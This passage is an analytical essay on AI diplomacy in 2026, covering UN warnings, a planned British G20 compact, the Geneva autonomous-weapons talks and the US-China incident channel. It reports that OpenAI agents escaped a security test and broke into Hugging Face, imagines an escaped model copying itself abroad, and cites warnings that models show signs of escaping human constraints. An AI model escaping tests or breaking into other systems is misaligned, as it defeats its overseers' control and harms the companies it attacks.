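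The tone was more urgent when the General Assembly opened in September. Aguirre gives the order of events:

- On Monday, September 21, the scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control.
- On Tuesday, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.
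- On Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

This was the strongest language on AI yet used at the UN, but the 22 countries are a small minority of its 193 members. The Security Council could in theory order every country to obey a limit on AI, but the United States and China can each veto such an order.

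Britain plans to lead the next multilateral attempt. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control.

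The G20 is a promising place to seek a consensus. It includes the United States, China and South Korea, and the Netherlands has a voice through the European Union. Of the places that matter most for making advanced chips, only Taiwan is missing. But the G20 also works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Its leaders usually meet late in the year, so they may not adopt a compact until the end of 2027. By then, on current trends, equivalents of the best models of December 2026 will have been available to download for several months.

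### Twelve years on autonomous weapons

The longest-running consensus talks on AI concern weapons that can choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus.

Diplomats held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014. They agreed in 2016 to set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the members adopted 11 nonbinding guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty at the convention's review conference in 2021, but Russia, India, the United States and others opposed this, and the members agreed only to keep talking.

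In 2023 the group got a clearer task, to write the elements of a possible agreement in time for the next review conference in November 2026. Pressure was also growing outside Geneva. Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations in New York. Russia was one of the three states that voted against, and in Geneva it could have blocked the decision alone.

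In September 2026 the group adopted its report by consensus, and more than 70 countries said they were ready to begin negotiating a binding treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, argued that the time for discussion was over because governments had agreed on the elements of a treaty.

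But they had not agreed to be bound by one. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the proposal fell short and that the members agreed instead, on November 21, to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but accepted that people might focus on what it lacked. Activists blamed military powers, including Russia and the United States, for blocking stronger language.

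A government can easily approve a rule's wording while it is still free to reject the rule. If the new deadline holds, diplomats will have spent 14 years reaching a text that countries might then take several more years to ratify.

In 2014 the weapons were mostly a future worry. By September 2026, Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, was warning that the technology already existed and was spreading beyond a few advanced countries. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told the Associated Press that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy". Negotiators could still agree to restrict how armies use these weapons, but they have missed the chance to do so before the capability spread.

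### Would it help to drop the consensus rule?

In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark blames the consensus principle for an "empty agreement". He urges frustrated governments to take the issue to an assembly that decides by majority vote.

This has partly worked before. In 1996 the members of the same weapons convention could agree only on modest rules for landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, and they signed one 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. A ban can still do some good without them, because it binds every country that joins and makes the others look bad.

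Frontier AI is less suited to that approach. The United States and China have together received about 82 per cent of AI compute since 2022, so a treaty that neither joined would cover at most about 18 per cent. It might keep companies from moving their data centres abroad, but the leading developers could continue at home. Majority voting stops small countries from delaying a treaty, but it can't make the United States or China join.

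The weapons talks may also be too pessimistic a guide to talks on AGI. An army generally expects its autonomous drones to attack the enemy, so the country that owns them sees mostly benefits. The great powers could have a stronger reason to accept limits on superintelligence if they fear it would turn on its builders. The twelve years of talks in Geneva are better evidence of what happens when great powers want to keep a technology than of how long diplomats need to write a treaty.

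### The United States and China

Biden and Xi agreed to the talks in 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides did not meet again in that format before Biden left office.

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in their accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily claim that it agreed to something else. But the statement covers only one decision, which neither country was likely to hand to a machine, and it gives neither a way to check whether the other is complying.

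Nearly two years later, the Trump administration returned to the subject through its trade talks. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry says the two countries held a first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation system in September. It was the first only within that system, because the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024. Xi then spent three days in Washington on a state visit that ended on September 25.

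The American and Chinese governments each published an account of what their leaders had agreed. The American account is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports its main points on AI. The Chinese account is much shorter, at least in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a news agency bulletin of a few sentences. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general, so an agreement on "SI" does not necessarily concern systems that surpass humans.

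The two presidents met again on November 19 in Shenzhen. Comparing the accounts of both meetings shows how little the two sides have jointly confirmed:

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (September) | In the fact sheet | In Xinhua's report |
| A channel for AI incidents (September) | In the fact sheet | In Xinhua's report |
| Both sides will call AI "super intelligence" (September) | In the fact sheet | Xinhua still writes "artificial intelligence" |
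| AI should stay under human control (November) | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used similar words beforehand | Xi said so, according to Xinhua |
| "Joint guardrails" are necessary (November) | Trump said the two had agreed on this | Not in Xinhua's report |
| Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI (November) | Bessent said so on television | Not in Xinhua's report |

The dialogue and the channel are the only agreements that appear in both countries' accounts, and even these lack details. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American model escaped and copied itself to a server in Shanghai, the channel would give officials somebody to call, but it wouldn't oblige them to call within an hour or to hand over the technical details China would need to find the copy.

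In a speech on November 10, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent predicted that the dialogue would go further, with the two countries exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. This is only one side's expectation, but such an exchange would be useful because governments can't write a limit on dangerous capabilities until they can measure them the same way. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) had already described Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs during the visit.

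### What happened in Shenzhen

The Chinese account of the November meeting is a Xinhua report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, but the report mentions no new commitment on AI. Trump's remark about joint guardrails, recounted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), included no details.

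According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent made a larger claim the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

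These rules are very different. The first would apply to a drone choosing which truck to hit, while the last would let the drone choose as long as a general had ordered the offensive. With a written text, the two governments would have had to pick one. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

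The timing also makes it hard to know how much the American government meant by Bessent's remarks. He spoke on Friday, November 20, and the next day the talks in Geneva ended with activists accusing the United States of helping to block binding rules on weapons that kill without human control. An American official could reasonably reply that a deal with China is worth more than a treaty that Russia might ignore, but in that case the deal should exist in writing.

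Competition continued throughout. On Monday of the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the United States had to keep its lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) had seen the same mixture of shared danger and continuing rivalry after the September meeting.

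Trade officials can offer concessions on tariffs or farm goods in return for concessions on AI, but running AI diplomacy through them also ties the dialogue to disputes unrelated to AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the September summit extended the two countries' trade truce by only two months. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two presidents. Those contacts will get their first real test if the truce collapses. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

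### What the two governments do at home

A government that plans to accept limits on AI has to prepare its own officials and companies, so its domestic policy gives some idea of its intentions. In China, the clearest signal is *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned in November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Thorbecke also thinks it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a minor concern.

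Qiushi matters because officials read it to learn what the Party wants them to think, but an essay there doesn't commit the government to anything. China is also behind the United States in AI and would benefit if the United States slowed down, so a cynic in Washington could read the warning as a bargaining move. China could answer that suspicion by making a sacrifice of its own, such as holding back a dangerous open-weight model.

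American policy mixes voluntary and compulsory measures. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives officials access to top models before release, and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like a licensing system in practice.

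This gives Washington the ability to stop an American company from releasing a model, which most promises to other countries would require. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. China can't match the rules without seeing them, and it can't tell whether American officials are checking for loss of control or only for threats to American security. Publishing the tests, with the dangerous details removed, would be an easy way to make the framework useful in negotiations.

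### Did the break-in speed up diplomacy?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about nine weeks, the UN panel had issued a warning, 22 countries had issued their declaration, and the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The timing alone does not show that the break-in caused all three.

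The case is strongest at the UN. In early July, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the scientific panel's report focused on human rights, children and democracy. By September the panel was warning about failing safeguards, and Aguirre links that warning to the break-in. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was also one of the three executives who briefed the Security Council. The Council seems unlikely to have chosen him if nobody had attacked his company.

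The evidence is weaker for the two-country talks. Trump had announced in November 2025 that Xi would make a state visit in 2026, so the break-in can't explain why the leaders met, though it may have changed what they discussed. The timing is also weak evidence, because with summits in May, September, November and December, any incident that summer would have come less than four months before one of them.

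The AI's escape may well have put AI on the agenda. Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in the talks before the September summit, and such a channel is an obvious response to an escaped AI. But in 2025, Scher and colleagues had already included secure lines between officials in their proposed route to a halt. Other events could also have put AI on the agenda, including the big jump in AI's hacking ability in April and the statement from AI company employees in late July. These events all happened within four months, so we can't tell from the dates alone which one moved the diplomats. The two governments' draft agendas from before and after July would be much better evidence.

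The autonomous weapons talks are a rough comparison. Diplomats there heard the same warnings that summer about AI escaping human control, yet in November they accepted another two years of discussion. Public alarm seems to have helped where governments already had a meeting planned and could take a step that required little of them, but it did not persuade a great power to accept a restriction it had resisted for years.

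After the break-in, governments made modest progress by agreeing to talk more and to warn each other. Two months after the break-in, Trump was still rejecting international schemes to govern AI, and no government had accepted a new limit on its own developers through either track.

### How far each track has moved

The two-country talks have recently moved faster. They produced one sentence on nuclear weapons between November 2023 and mid-2026, then a dialogue and an incident channel within one week in September. The multilateral talks have produced more that is likely to last, including a treaty, a scientific panel and a regular forum. Neither has produced a binding limit on frontier AI.

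Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage route towards a halt, and the incident channel belongs to the second stage. The two governments have announced none of that stage's other measures, such as advance notice of large training runs, and they have skipped most of the first stage.

No government on either track has publicly proposed a numerical cap on training, exchanged a list of its chips with a rival, or let foreign inspectors practise in one of its data centres. Chip lists and practice inspections are the steps to watch for if the talks become serious, because a list would restrict nobody and inspectors could practise without a treaty.

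Leaders are due to meet in Miami in December, a British compact is planned for some time in 2027, and an accord on autonomous weapons is possible in 2028. At the pace of the first strategic arms talks, an agreement on AI training could be working by mid-2029, but only if serious negotiations began in January 2027. None of the planned meetings is such a negotiation, and each month that the start slips delays the agreement by a month.
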